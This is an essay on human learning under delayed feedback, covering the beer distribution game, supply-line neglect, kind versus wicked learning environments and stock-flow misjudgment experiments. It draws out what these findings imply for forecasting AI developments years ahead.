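# Human learning under delayed feedback, and what it implies for forecasting AI

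## What does a person need in order to learn from experience?

Learning under delayed feedback means improving one's judgment when the results of a decision or forecast arrive long afterwards. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly by having people control a small simulated system, such as a factory or a forest fire, and observing whether they improve. Researchers in system dynamics, which models how companies, populations and economies change over time, ran some of the best-known experiments. One of these is the beer distribution game, in which players order goods along a supply chain.

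Most people have experienced a mild form of delayed feedback in an unfamiliar shower. The water is cold, so they turn the handle toward hot. Nothing changes for ten seconds, because the cold water already in the pipe has to come out first. They turn the handle further, scald themselves, and then turn it back too far. They can still learn to control the temperature fairly well, because a ten-second lag allows thirty tries in five minutes, and they can practice on the same shower the next day.

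A person who in 2026 puts a 30% probability on an event happening in 2045 has to wait nineteen years for a single outcome, and even that will be weak evidence about how good the forecast was. If a colleague had said 60% and the event happens, the evidence favors the colleague by two to one, because the colleague gave the outcome twice the probability. One coin toss landing heads is equally strong evidence that the coin has two heads rather than one.

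### The learning loop

John Sterman, a system dynamics researcher at MIT, described learning as a loop in "Learning in and about complex systems" (1994). A person makes a decision based on a mental model, which is their beliefs about how something works. The decision changes the world, usually along with many other causes. The person then gets some information about the changed world through their own senses, a thermometer or a quarterly report. They compare this information with what they expected, revise their mental model, and use the revised model to make their next decision.

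Information can also change a person's next decision without changing their mental model. Someone takes this shortcut when they turn the shower handle back because the water is too hot. To do better in the next hotel, they need the full loop, which means realizing that this shower is slow and that slow showers call for patience.

When feedback is delayed, people usually make more decisions before a result arrives, so it could belong to any of several earlier ones. Psychologists call this the credit assignment problem. Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025) built an experiment around it in *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*. The reward for one choice arrived only in a later trial, just after the participant had picked between two symbols that had no bearing on that reward. People also seem to give delayed feedback less weight. In the experiments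 of *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (2026), immediate feedback got roughly twice the weight of delayed feedback.

Noise is the part of feedback that comes from chance. For example, somebody downstairs runs a tap, the shower goes cold for a moment, and the person in it concludes something false about the handle. The usual remedy is repetition, since chance effects average out over many tries. Noise and delay together are worse than either alone, because a long delay leaves few tries to average over.

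Confounding is worse, because repetition doesn't fix it. Feedback is confounded when acting on a judgment also changes the outcome, so no one can tell from the outcome whether the judgment was right. Suppose a father thinks his daughter will fail mathematics and hires a tutor, and she passes. He can't tell whether he was wrong about her or the tutor was good, and seeing a hundred tutored children wouldn't help. He would need to see some similar children go without a tutor, which a worried parent won't allow.

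### Stocks, flows and dynamic decisions

In system dynamics, a *stock* is a quantity that builds up or drains away, such as the water in a bathtub, and *flows* are the rates at which it does so. Debt is a stock, and each month's overspending is a flow into it. Someone who halves their overspending has reduced the flow, but their debt still grows every month.

The *supply line* is whatever a person has ordered or set in motion that has not yet taken effect. In the shower, it is the hot water on its way up the pipe. A person forgets the supply line when they take a second painkiller twenty minutes after the first because the headache is still there.

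*Outcome feedback* is information about how a decision or forecast turned out, such as whether it rained or whether a headache went away. *Action feedback* is the change in the environment that a person's own earlier decisions cause and their later decisions must deal with. For example, a tired office worker drinks coffee late in the afternoon, sleeps badly, and wakes up more tired than before. The worker may have good outcome feedback, since coffee helps within the hour, but still not realize that yesterday's coffee is partly why they want more today. The action feedback arrives overnight and seems like ordinary tiredness.

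Psychologists call a task that combines these a dynamic decision task. The psychologist Ward Edwards defined it in 1962 as a series of decisions that depend on one another, made while the state of things changes both by itself and through those decisions. The shower fits this definition, as do steering a ship and managing a fishery, but choosing a dish from a menu does not.

*In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* (Hsiao and Richardson, 1999) uses Edwards's three characteristics to organize a review of 33 experiments published between 1978 and 1997. The tasks range from conversation with a simulated person to a simulated property market. Some researchers added a running clock, so that in a fire-fighting task, for example, the fire keeps burning while the participant thinks. The only study in the review that tested whether the clock made the task harder found no difference. The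 reviewers suspect that the lags in the fire-fighting task were already so long that the clock could add little difficulty.

### Steering and predicting

In a *control task* a person steers a system toward a goal, while in a *forecasting task* they only predict what it will do. Nearly all the tasks in the dynamic decision literature are control tasks. Holt and Osman (2017), in *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control*, describe the field as the study of people who have to control a number of interrelated elements. AI forecasting is mostly a forecasting task, because someone who gives a probability for 2045 usually has no way to steer the outcome.

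In daily life people predict and control things at the same time. *Prediction, Explanation, and Control* (2023) gives the example of a highway driver who predicts what the next car will do and may also honk to change it. The paper criticizes psychologists for mostly studying these abilities separately. Magda Osman and Maarten Speekenbrink compared them by training some people to control a system and others to predict it. According to an editorial, *Dynamics of decision-making*, the people who had learned to control the system could also use their knowledge to predict it, but those who had learned to predict it could not use theirs for control.

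One plausible reason is that a controller can run experiments by changing an input and observing the effect, whereas a forecaster has to wait for inputs to change, and several may change at the same time. However, forecasters whom nobody listens to avoid action feedback, which causes much of the trouble in control tasks, because their forecasts don't affect the outcome.

A second reason not to treat the two as one skill is that, in several of the experiments Hsiao and Richardson review, people got better at running a system without getting better at answering questions about it. Donald Broadbent and a colleague reported this in 1978, and later experiments repeated it with tasks such as a simulated sugar factory. In some of them, practice made the answers worse. Sanderson objected in 1989 that the participants hadn't practiced enough, and found that performance and stated knowledge rose together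 over a two-day session, though Sanderson also measured the knowledge differently. The dispute matters here because a forecast is a stated answer to a question about the system, so a forecaster needs more than skill at running it.

### When intuition deserves trust

The best-known account of what people need in order to learn from experience came from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Gary Klein had spent his career admiring the intuitions of fire commanders, and Daniel Kahneman had spent his documenting errors of judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them, which takes long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

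Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could spot infants with a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and found real cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the reverse of the signs in adults. The nurses could learn these cues because the cues existed, and because they had seen enough sick infants and found out soon enough which ones were sick.

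An environment can be regular without being certain. Poker is regular because good play reliably improves a player's chances, even though any one hand may go badly. Kahneman and Klein use the term "zero-validity" for the opposite extreme, environments where no available cue predicts the outcome. Their examples are the prices of individual stocks and long-term political forecasts. For the latter, they cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study, in which experts did no better at long-range political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers, and they conclude that the task is impossible.

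That conclusion seems too quick, because hardly anyone gets rapid, unequivocal feedback on long-range political forecasts. The failure of Tetlock's experts to beat novices could mean that there was nothing to learn, or that they had no chance to learn. Better feedback could help forecasters improve only if there is something to learn.

Kahneman and Klein's claims about confidence are better supported. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The training school sent back statistics showing that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure that he knew each candidate. He named this the illusion of validity.

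The two authors also think that expertise is usually uneven, or "fractionated". A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but have no skill in judging whether its shares are cheap. Such professionals get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The confidence they gain from short-term judgments can then carry over to long-term ones, and neither they nor the people listening to them can easily see where their skill ends.

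### Kind and wicked environments

A person can learn something false from experience, which is worse than learning nothing. Early in the twentieth century, a New York physician was famous for diagnosing typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before the symptoms were clear. He went from bed to bed without washing his hands and gave typhoid to the patients he picked out, so each case seemed to confirm his method.

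Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a *wicked* learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and experience leads people to the right conclusions. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) made the distinction more exact in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. They separate the setting where a person learns from the setting where the person applies the lesson, and ask how well the two match.

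Their running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose among job candidates. If test scores track later performance, the environment is kind, and it stays kind if the relation is loose, so long as the looseness is random. It turns wicked when the mismatch is systematic, which can come about in several ways:

- The manager never hires low scorers, so she never finds out how they would have done.
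- The local university lowers its standards and the best graduates vanish from the pool, but she doesn't know it.
- Those she hires get excellent mentors, so they perform well whatever the test was worth.
- She goes by physical appearance, which has nothing to do with the job.

More data won't necessarily fix any of these problems. Seeing a thousand well-mentored recruits will only make her more confident in the test. This is the earlier difference between noise and confounding, described as a property of the environment. Hogarth and colleagues also point out that predictions can be worse in a kind but very noisy environment than in a mildly wicked one.

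Two of their points apply especially to long forecasts. They class prediction beyond the range of past data as wicked, even if the forecaster has done nothing to distort the record. They also say that environments that change over time are likely to be wicked, unless a person can learn the pattern of change from past experience, as people learn the seasons. Someone forecasting a fast-moving technology would need to know whether its changes follow a learnable pattern, and may have only one history to judge from.

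### Which experts do well

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the environment's effect on learning shows up in the records of whole professions. Decision researchers had a low opinion of experts and cognitive scientists had a high one, largely, he thought, because decision researchers studied people like clinical psychologists while cognitive scientists studied people like physicists. In his review, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts showed expertise, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some of their tasks and poorly at others.

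He then looked for the features of the work that separated good performance from bad:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do poorly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays still | what they judge keeps changing |
| the decision concerns things | the decision concerns behavior |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree on what they are looking at |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
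| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | each task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem breaks into parts | the problem does not break into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

The table is a useful checklist but a weak explanation, because Shanteau worked backward from professions whose performance he already knew, and the features tend to occur together. A grain inspector has a still object, a repeating task and quick feedback, so we can't tell which of the three explains the inspector's success. Later writers have mostly focused on two of the features. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015), say that expertise requires immediate and accurate feedback, and that experience can supply it only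 where the task is predictable.

Larrick and Feiler also ask how anyone knows who the experts are. Many studies use credentials or the opinion of peers, but Larrick and Feiler prefer superior performance that a person can reproduce. In a profession with quick results, the two standards can come to pick out the same people, because colleagues see who gets things right. When results take decades, reputations form long before the results come in.

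People often make forecasts about AI ten or twenty years ahead, and most of these long-range forecasts haven't reached their dates yet. Can a person learn from experience to make such forecasts well after seeing so few outcomes? If feedback from outcomes comes too slowly, can anything else replace it?

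## What does the beer distribution game show?

The beer distribution game grew out of a problem at General Electric's household appliance plant in Kentucky. In 1956 and 1957, people at the company told Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics, that the plant would run three shifts a day, seven days a week, and then lay off half its workers two or three years later. They blamed the business cycle, but that didn't entirely persuade Forrester. He worked through the plant's decisions by hand, using one notebook line per week, and found that production would swing even if customers bought the same amount every week. *The Beer Game*, by Martinez-Moyano, Rahn and Spencer, recounts how this exercise became a classroom game, which by 1973 was about beer.

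If Forrester was right, the managers were causing the swings themselves and hadn't learned this from years of running the plant. The game lets researchers watch people do something similar in about ninety minutes.

### How the game works

Four players run a brewery's supply chain, as its retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Beer moves down the chain toward the customers, and orders move up it. Each week a player receives whatever beer has arrived, ships what the next player down has ordered, and makes only one decision, which is how much to order from the next player up. The factory player orders production instead.

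An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and get filled, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive. A player therefore waits at least four weeks, and longer if the supplier has run out. The factory always waits three weeks, because it can brew any amount. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes but can't yet ship costs $1.00 a week. Ideally, a player holds very little beer without ever running out.

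Sterman used the game as an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a version of which appeared in *Management Science* in 1989. His games began in balance, with 12 cases in every player's stock and four cases a week flowing through the chain. In week 5, customer demand rose to eight cases a week and stayed there. Nothing else from outside disturbed the chain.

Only the retailer saw what customers bought, by turning over a card each week. The players weren't supposed to talk, but they sat side by side and could see the piles of pennies that represented one another's beer. Everyone put a dollar into a pot, which went to the team with the lowest total cost. Sterman told them the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody would run down their stock as the end approached.

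He collected 48 games with 192 players over four years. The players, who were business executives and MIT students from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, kept their own records by hand. He threw out every game with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11 games and 44 players. This probably made people look a little better than they were, because the errors were slightly more common in the games with the largest swings and highest costs.

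### What the players did

The average team's costs were $2,028, about ten times Sterman's benchmark of $204. He calculated the benchmark by simulating all four positions with a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had, then searching for the settings with the lowest cost. The comparison is rough. A better rule might have cost less than $204, but the benchmark also benefited from some hindsight, because Sterman tuned the settings on a game whose demand settled at eight cases, which no player could have known in advance.

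The pattern of the orders is more informative than the cost. These are averages over the eleven games:

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of the highest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Most cases owed | – | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Most cases in stock | – | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |

Customers raised their orders by four cases, but the increase grew as it passed up the supply chain, and the factory raised its orders by 28. The extra beer arrived after the players had stopped needing it. Between weeks 20 and 25 the typical player owed 35 cases, and a few weeks later the same player had 40 in stock. Orders and stocks rose and fell in a cycle that took 21 weeks on average, although customer demand had changed only once.

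### The ordering rule

Every team produced much the same wave, which suggested to Sterman that the players were ordering in much the same way. He proposed that they used a rule of thumb:

order = max(0, expected demand + *a* × (*S′* − stock − *b* × supply line))

*Expected demand* is what the player thinks the next player down will order. Sterman modeled it as a running average of past orders, with more weight on recent weeks. A player who orders exactly this amount replaces what goes out, so the stock stays the same.

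The rest of the formula corrects for having too little beer or too much. *Stock* means cases on hand minus cases owed. The supply line includes orders in the mail, orders in the supplier's backlog, and beer on a truck. *S′* is the player's target. The fraction *a* is how much of the gap the player tries to close each week, so a player with *a* = 1 orders everything missing at once. The fraction *b* is how much of the supply line the player counts, so a player with *b* = 0 ignores orders until they arrive. The "max(0, …)" is there because players can't order a negative amount of beer.

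Sterman derived this formula by adding two corrections. A player wants a stock of *S\** and orders a fraction *a* of any shortfall from it. The player also wants a supply line of *SL\** and orders a fraction *c* of any shortfall from that. The sum is *a*(*S\** − stock) + *c*(*SL\** − supply line), which becomes the correction in the formula if *b* is *c*/*a* and *S′* is *S\** + *b* × *SL\**.

He compares a player with *b* = 0 to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes and stops only when the first plate arrives.

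For each player, Sterman chose the values that best reproduced that player's orders. The rule accounted for 71% of the variation in orders on average, which is good but not conclusive, since a rule with four adjustable numbers can fit many patterns of orders. He also simulated the game using the fitted rules. Actual costs were about 1.1 times the simulated costs overall, though the match for individual players was loose.

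The average *b* was 0.34 among the 40 players for whom he could estimate it, compared with a best value of 1 in the benchmark. Only five players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line, and for 15 the estimate wasn't distinguishable from zero.

A small example shows what this does. Suppose a player is 20 cases short, has a three-week delay, and uses *a* = 0.65. Suppose also that the player forecasts demand perfectly and replaces it every week, so that only the extra orders matter:

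| Week | Extra order if *b* = 0 | Extra order if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 × 20 = 13 | 0.65 × 20 = 13 |
| 2 | 0.65 × 20 = 13 | 0.65 × (20 − 13) = 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.65 × 20 = 13 | 0.65 × (20 − 17.6) = 1.6 |
| Total | 39 | about 19 |

No beer has arrived by week 3, so the player who looks only at the stock sees the same shortage of 20 each time and responds to it in full. When the 39 cases come in, the shortage becomes a surplus of 19. The player who counts the supply line ends up with almost exactly the stock they wanted.

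These numbers come from a real player, who ran the factory for a team called Grizzly and whose orders fit *a* = 0.65 and *b* = 0. When Grizzly's distributor raised its orders from 4 cases a week to 20, the factory raised its own from 4 to 50. The factory later had 69 cases in stock, while the distributor was ordering about five a week. The factory player on the Suds team faced a larger surge in demand, with the distributor's orders reaching 50. But this player counted the whole supply line and corrected only about a third of any gap each week, and the factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's.

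Neglecting the supply line does much less harm to a player who reacts gently. In the example, someone with *b* = 0 and *a* = 0.1 would order two extra cases a week, six in all, and would still be short when the first ones arrived. Many of Sterman's players reacted fairly gently, with an average *a* of 0.26. Neglect causes trouble when it is combined with urgency, and most people feel urgency as unfilled orders pile up.

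### Whom the players blamed

After the game, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought customers had been ordering. Most drew a wave that climbed from four cases a week to a peak between 12 and 40, then fell to between zero and 12. The factory and distributor players tended to draw the biggest waves. Only a small fraction drew anything close to a constant line. Many players were shocked when he showed them the real orders, and some said they didn't believe it.

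Most players blamed the customers for their results. They thought customers had asked for more and more beer and then lost interest just as it arrived. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the trouble. When Sterman asked how they could do better, many said they needed better forecasts of customer demand.

This mistake is partly forgivable. The factory player sees only the distributor's orders, which do surge and collapse, and it is natural to suppose that customer demand did the same. But the factory player causes some of the surge. When the factory runs out of beer, it ships late, and a distributor who neglects the supply line keeps ordering more because nothing has arrived. The factory player then sees those orders as a jump in demand. This is the action feedback described in the previous section, but to the factory player it looks exactly like an outside event.

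Sterman calls such errors *misperceptions of feedback*. The term covers people's failure to allow for delays and for what they already have on order, and their failure to notice that they are changing the conditions they will later face.

The misplaced blame matters for learning because people revise whatever they think went wrong. A player who has lost a lot of money and thinks the customers were fickle will revise the part of their mental model about customers and leave their way of ordering alone. But the player in the worked example already had a perfect forecast of demand, and with *b* = 0 still ordered twice what was needed. Revising their beliefs about customers would not have helped, because the mistake was in how they counted the beer on order.

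A player who blamed fickle customers would also tend to keep blaming them after another game. The player would order the same way, the wave would come back, and it would look like more evidence that customers were fickle, much as each new typhoid case looked like more evidence to the physician with the unwashed hands.

The players had fairly good outcome feedback. They saw their stock and backlog every week, and with a four-week delay in a 36-week game, they had time to see the results of many orders. Sterman concluded that outcome feedback alone may not be enough if people's explanations lead them away from the cause. If that also holds for long-range forecasters, getting their results sooner may not be enough to improve their forecasts.

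Sterman's claim about learning is less well supported than the numbers on ordering. He described the players' drawings and complaints in general terms and didn't count them. He inferred the effect on learning from what players said after a game and didn't test whether their explanations made them play worse later, which is a separate question from whether repeated play helps.

### Could the players have been ordering sensibly?

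Orders that vary more and more as they go up a supply chain are so common in business that they have a name, the *bullwhip effect*. They don't prove that anyone is making a mistake. In 1997, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang described four ways in which perfectly rational managers would produce them:

- Managers forecast from recent orders, so a rise in orders also raises their forecasts and the stock they want to hold.
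- When goods are scarce and suppliers ration them, buyers ask for more than they need.
- Buyers save on fixed costs by placing one big order instead of several small ones.
- Buyers stock up when prices are low.

The rules of the game exclude most of this. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, point out that players don't compete for beer, the factory can brew any amount, small orders cost no more per case than big ones, and prices never change. But Sterman's design doesn't rule out forecasting, because his players didn't know how much customers would order, and demand did change. A retailer who sees demand suddenly double might reasonably wonder whether it will double again, and order extra.

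So some of the swing in Sterman's games could have been sensible. The low values of *b* are harder to explain this way. A player who expects a boom should aim for more beer in total, but still has no reason to ignore the beer already on its way.

Croson and Donohue closed the gap by telling all the players that customers would buy from zero to eight cases each week, with every number equally likely. This information stayed on the board in large letters throughout the game. They also replaced the winner-takes-all prize, which gives a team that is far behind little reason to keep trying, and instead paid each player $5 plus up to $20 depending on the team's costs. Under these conditions, each player's best strategy in theory is simply to order as many cases as were just ordered from them, which adds no variation.

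The 44 business students, who played in 11 teams, added a lot of variation to the orders. Orders varied more at one position than at the position below it in 82% of the comparisons, where chance would give 50%. On average, players reduced their next order by 0.24 of a case for each extra case in stock, and by only 0.03 for each extra case on order. They should have reduced it by a full case for either. All 44 players gave less weight to cases on order than to cases in stock.

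Croson and Donohue also ran the game with members of a professional association of logistics managers, to check whether students were just bad at it. The managers' swings were smaller, but 15 of 16 still underweighted the supply line. The test was informal and unpaid, and many of the managers already knew the game, which should have helped them. The researchers excluded a fifth team, which had done worse than any other, because its distributor and factory had colluded.

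### Does it help to see everyone's stock?

Players might neglect the supply line because they can't see what is happening to it. They can't tell whether an order is on a truck or waiting for a supplier who has run out of stock. In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue gave another 44 students a chart of all four players' stocks, updated every week.

Players neglected the supply line almost as much as before, and 42 of the 44 still gave it less weight than the stock. Orders did become steadier, mostly at the top of the chain, where their variance fell by about half for distributors and by over a third for factories. Retailers barely improved. According to Croson and Donohue, the chart let players higher up the chain see a shortage building below them and prepare for the orders it would bring.

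Even this benefit is uncertain. *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) repeated the comparison with far more students at two universities. The difference was just significant by the usual standard among 224 students at the University of Wisconsin-Madison (*p* = 0.048). It was in the same direction but not significant among 260 students at the University of Texas at Dallas (*p* = 0.221). The original result was also borderline, at *p* = 0.056 by the same test. Conditions differed between the sites, since the pandemic spread the Dallas sessions across two years and some students there played from home. The replication measured only how much orders varied, so it did not test the finding about the supply line.

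### What if the players distrust one another?

Another defense of the players is that they can set off the wave even if they all know the right policy, because they may not trust each other to follow it. Suppose you know exactly what customers will buy but expect your teammates to order badly. Then it makes sense to hold some extra beer, and the only way to get it is to order more than you need. That order surprises your supplier, who concludes that the players downstream are ordering badly and orders extra as well.

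In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue, Sterman and colleagues (2014) tested this with 160 new participants. They made the game very easy. Customers bought four cases every week, everyone knew this, and the number stayed on every screen. All the players passed a quiz that asked about it. The chain started in balance, so a team could minimize its costs by ordering four cases every week.

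None of the ten teams in the basic version stayed close to that. Excluding two extreme teams, the highest factory order averaged 215 cases. A wholesaler in one of those two teams ordered 30,000 cases in a single week. The median *b* was 0.08.

Several players commented that they knew four was the right order but didn't trust their teammates to know it or stick to it. Excluding the extreme teams, 72% of players departed from four before anything unusual had happened to them, mostly by ordering more.

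The researchers then changed one or more of the conditions, with 40 people in each version:

| Version | Typical variation in orders | Median *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 15.7 (retailers only: 3.9) | 0.08 |
| Everyone hears the best ordering policy | 5.4 (retailers only: 2.5) | 0.10 |
| Everyone hears it, and computers play the other three positions | 1.7 | 0.14 |
| Basic game, but each player starts with 12 spare cases | 3.8 | 0.24 |

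Variation here is the standard deviation, in cases. People in the version with computers can fairly be compared only with retailers in the other games, because only those retailers also received steady orders from below.

Distrust, or something close to it, clearly matters. Orders became much steadier when players were told the best policy. When their partners were computers that followed it, players' orders were steadier than those of retailers in the basic game. Spare beer helped too, presumably because a player with extra stock doesn't have to panic over one large order. The researchers compare this to leaving more space behind the car ahead, which lets a driver ease off the gas when it slows instead of braking hard. The players' median *a* also seems to have fallen, from 0.47 in the basic game to between 0.24 and 0.28 in the others, though the differences were at best marginally significant.

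But players still neglected the supply line, and none of the differences in *b* from the basic game was statistically significant. The version with computers is the most informative, because these players knew the right policy, which explicitly included counting their outstanding orders, and knew that their partners would follow it. They had no reason to distrust their partners unless they doubted the experimenters. Even so, 69% departed from ordering four cases when nothing had prompted them to, about as many as in the basic game. Perhaps some were bored and wanted to see what would happen. Most of those who departed then failed to count what they had already ordered.

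The median of 0.14 describes only the people who played imperfectly. Nine of the 40 people in that version, given the answer and reliable partners, played perfectly by ordering four cases every week, and *b* can't be estimated from orders that never vary. The rest still made the old mistake, but it added little to their costs because the computers didn't magnify it.

### Is it really neglect?

Researchers infer from a player's orders that the player is ignoring the supply line. Their formula assumes that each player has a fixed target, which could mislead them. A player who counts every case on order, but responds to a shortage by wanting a bigger and bigger reserve, would also keep ordering while nothing arrives, and the formula might give that player a low *b*.

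About a fifth of the participants in the 2014 experiments seem to have hoarded, including many of the most extreme players. When Sterman let the target rise with incoming orders and with the supplier's delays, the new rule fitted their orders much better. For the wholesaler who ordered 30,000 cases, it explained more than 70% of the variation in orders, compared with less than 5% for the fixed-target rule. A moving target didn't significantly improve the fit for the other four-fifths, so hoarding can't replace neglect as the general explanation.

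The reason people neglect the supply line is less clear. Croson and colleagues thought limited attention might explain it. If so, players should account for more of the supply line when computers free them from worrying about their teammates, but the small rise in *b* gave little support for that idea. They also speculated that people prefer beer in stock to beer on order for the same deep-seated reasons that they prefer money now to money later, but their experiments didn't test this.

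Neglect may take another form outside the laboratory. Sterman thinks the problem there arises across whole markets, because each company knows its own supply line but hardly anything about its competitors'. He doesn't believe that real managers forget what they have on order, since their companies keep records. He points to commercial construction, machine tools and farm commodities, which all have long delays and a history of booms and gluts. A developer may know the week her own office building will open but have no idea how many others will open that year. Companies building data centers for AI may be in a similar position.

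## Why do people misjudge accumulation and growth?

The beer game is hard partly because of delays and teammates. But people also misjudge stocks and flows when they work alone, with no delays and all the information they need on one sheet of paper.

### How a stock adds up

The size of a stock at time *t* is its size at the start, plus everything that has flowed in since, minus everything that has flowed out:

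*S*(*t*) = *S*(0) + the sum of (inflow − outflow) over every period up to *t*

Suppose someone comes back from a holiday to 100 unanswered emails and answers 20 a day. Fifty new ones arrive on the first day, and ten fewer on each day after that:

| Day | New emails | Answered | Change | Unanswered at end of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | +30 | 130 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | +20 | 150 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | +10 | 160 |
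| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 160 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 150 |

The number of new emails falls every day, but the pile grows until the end of day 3. It stops growing only when the inflow falls to the level of the outflow. A stock rises whenever more comes in than goes out, even if the inflow is shrinking.

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub dynamics*, gave MIT graduate students a seemingly simple problem. The students saw a picture of a bathtub with graphs of the water running in and draining out, and had to sketch how much water was in the tub over time. Only 36% answered correctly, according to *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems* (Cronin and Gonzalez, 2007).

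### The department store

Sterman then devised an even simpler problem. A graph shows how many people enter and leave a department store in each of 30 minutes. Participants use it to answer four questions: when did the most people enter, when did the most leave, when were the most in the store, and when were the fewest in the store?

The first two questions only check whether someone can read the graph. The other two are about the stock, but they don't require any calculation. More people enter than leave until minute 13, and more leave than enter after that, so the store is fullest at minute 13, where the two lines cross. It is emptiest at the end, because the areas between the lines show that the later losses are about twice as large as the earlier gains.

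Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, showed 173 students in a graduate course at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a store each minute. All had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 95% read the graph correctly, but only 44% knew when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest.

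The most common mistake, made by 29% of the students, was to say that the store was fullest at minute 8. The gap between people entering and people leaving was widest at that point, so the store was filling fastest, but it kept filling for another five minutes. Another 17% of the students said the graph didn't contain enough information to answer.

Cronin and colleagues call this difficulty *stock-flow failure*. They ran further experiments to see whether some ordinary obstacle was causing it, such as a cluttered graph or a lack of effort. The table gives the share of people who answered the two stock questions correctly:

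| Who took part, and what they saw | People | Fullest | Emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIT:** original 30-minute graph | 173 | 44% | 31% |
| 12-minute line graph | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| 12-minute bar graph | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| 12-minute table of numbers | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| 12 minutes described in sentences | 59 | 47% | 42% |
| **Carnegie Mellon:** people in a store | 18 | 22% | 17% |
| water in a bathtub | 13 | 23% | 31% |
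| distance between two cars | 16 | 38% | 31% |
| **George Mason:** no reward | 37 | 19% | 22% |
| early release for correct answers, first attempt | 32 | 16% | 13% |
| **George Mason:** five-minute graph | 37 | 8% | 16% |
| five-minute graph after a warm-up exercise | 37 | 27% | 38% |

The students at the three universities differed, so comparisons make sense only within each group.

The first experiment tested whether the original graph showed too much data, or whether people have trouble with graphs in general. Cutting the data from 30 minutes to 12 didn't help significantly, and neither did replacing the graph with a table or sentences. Bar graphs may have worked slightly better than line graphs, but the difference was only marginally significant.

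The second experiment tried more familiar settings. One was a bathtub, and the students did no better with it. Each group had only 13 to 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Cronin and Gonzalez's earlier study, with 81 students, is somewhat stronger evidence. Some of them saw money going into and out of a bank account instead of people entering and leaving a store, and some expected the researchers to inspect their answers personally and compare their university with others. Neither change made a significant difference.

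### What happened when people heard they were wrong

In the third experiment, students could leave as soon as they had answered all four questions correctly, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. The task normally takes less than ten minutes, so getting all four right could save them most of the hour. They did no better on the first attempt than students with no such reward.

The researchers marked each wrong answer and had the student try again with the same graph. On the second attempt, only four of the 27 students who had misjudged when the store was fullest got it right, which raised the share of all students who had found the answer from 16% to 28%. That share rose to 56% on the third attempt and leveled off at 81%, compared with 84% for the minute when the store was emptiest. The rest still hadn't solved the problem when the hour ended.

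This was better outcome feedback than most people get. It was immediate and always correct, and nothing the students did could change the right answer. Even so, many of them didn't believe they had made a mistake when they were told.

Cronin and colleagues conclude that feedback helped only slowly. It may not have taught the students anything about stocks, because a graph has only a few prominent points, and someone who tries each in turn will eventually reach the one where the lines cross. Testing the students on a new graph would have shown whether they had learned the principle, but the researchers reused the old one.

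The fourth experiment began with a warm-up exercise. The store starts empty, ten people enter every minute and five leave, and the student writes down how many people are inside at the end of each minute for five minutes. The correct answers are 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen of the 37 students got this wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the change in each minute instead of the total.

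None of those 18 could then say when the store in the next graph was fullest, compared with 53% of those who had done the warm-up correctly. The exercise may have helped a little overall, although the students who didn't do it took part in a different semester. It is more useful as evidence that people fail in different ways. Some don't add up the flows even when asked for the total, and others can do the sum but don't see that they need the same idea for the next problem.

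### Why the stock seems to follow the flow

In the fifth experiment, 282 MIT students had to draw the number of people in the store over time instead of picking a minute. Each student saw one of eight patterns of people entering and leaving, and a drawing counted as correct if it had roughly the right shape. Overall, 54% drew it correctly. The share was 83% for the easiest pattern, where both flows were constant, and 19% for the hardest.

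About 71% of the incorrect drawings had the same shape as the inflow or the net flow. Cronin and colleagues call this the *correlation heuristic*, which means assuming that a stock has the same shape as its flow. In one pattern, for example, the outflow was constant and the inflow rose in a straight line. The stock should have risen faster and faster, in an upward curve. More than half of the students drew it incorrectly, and 89% of those drawings were straight lines.

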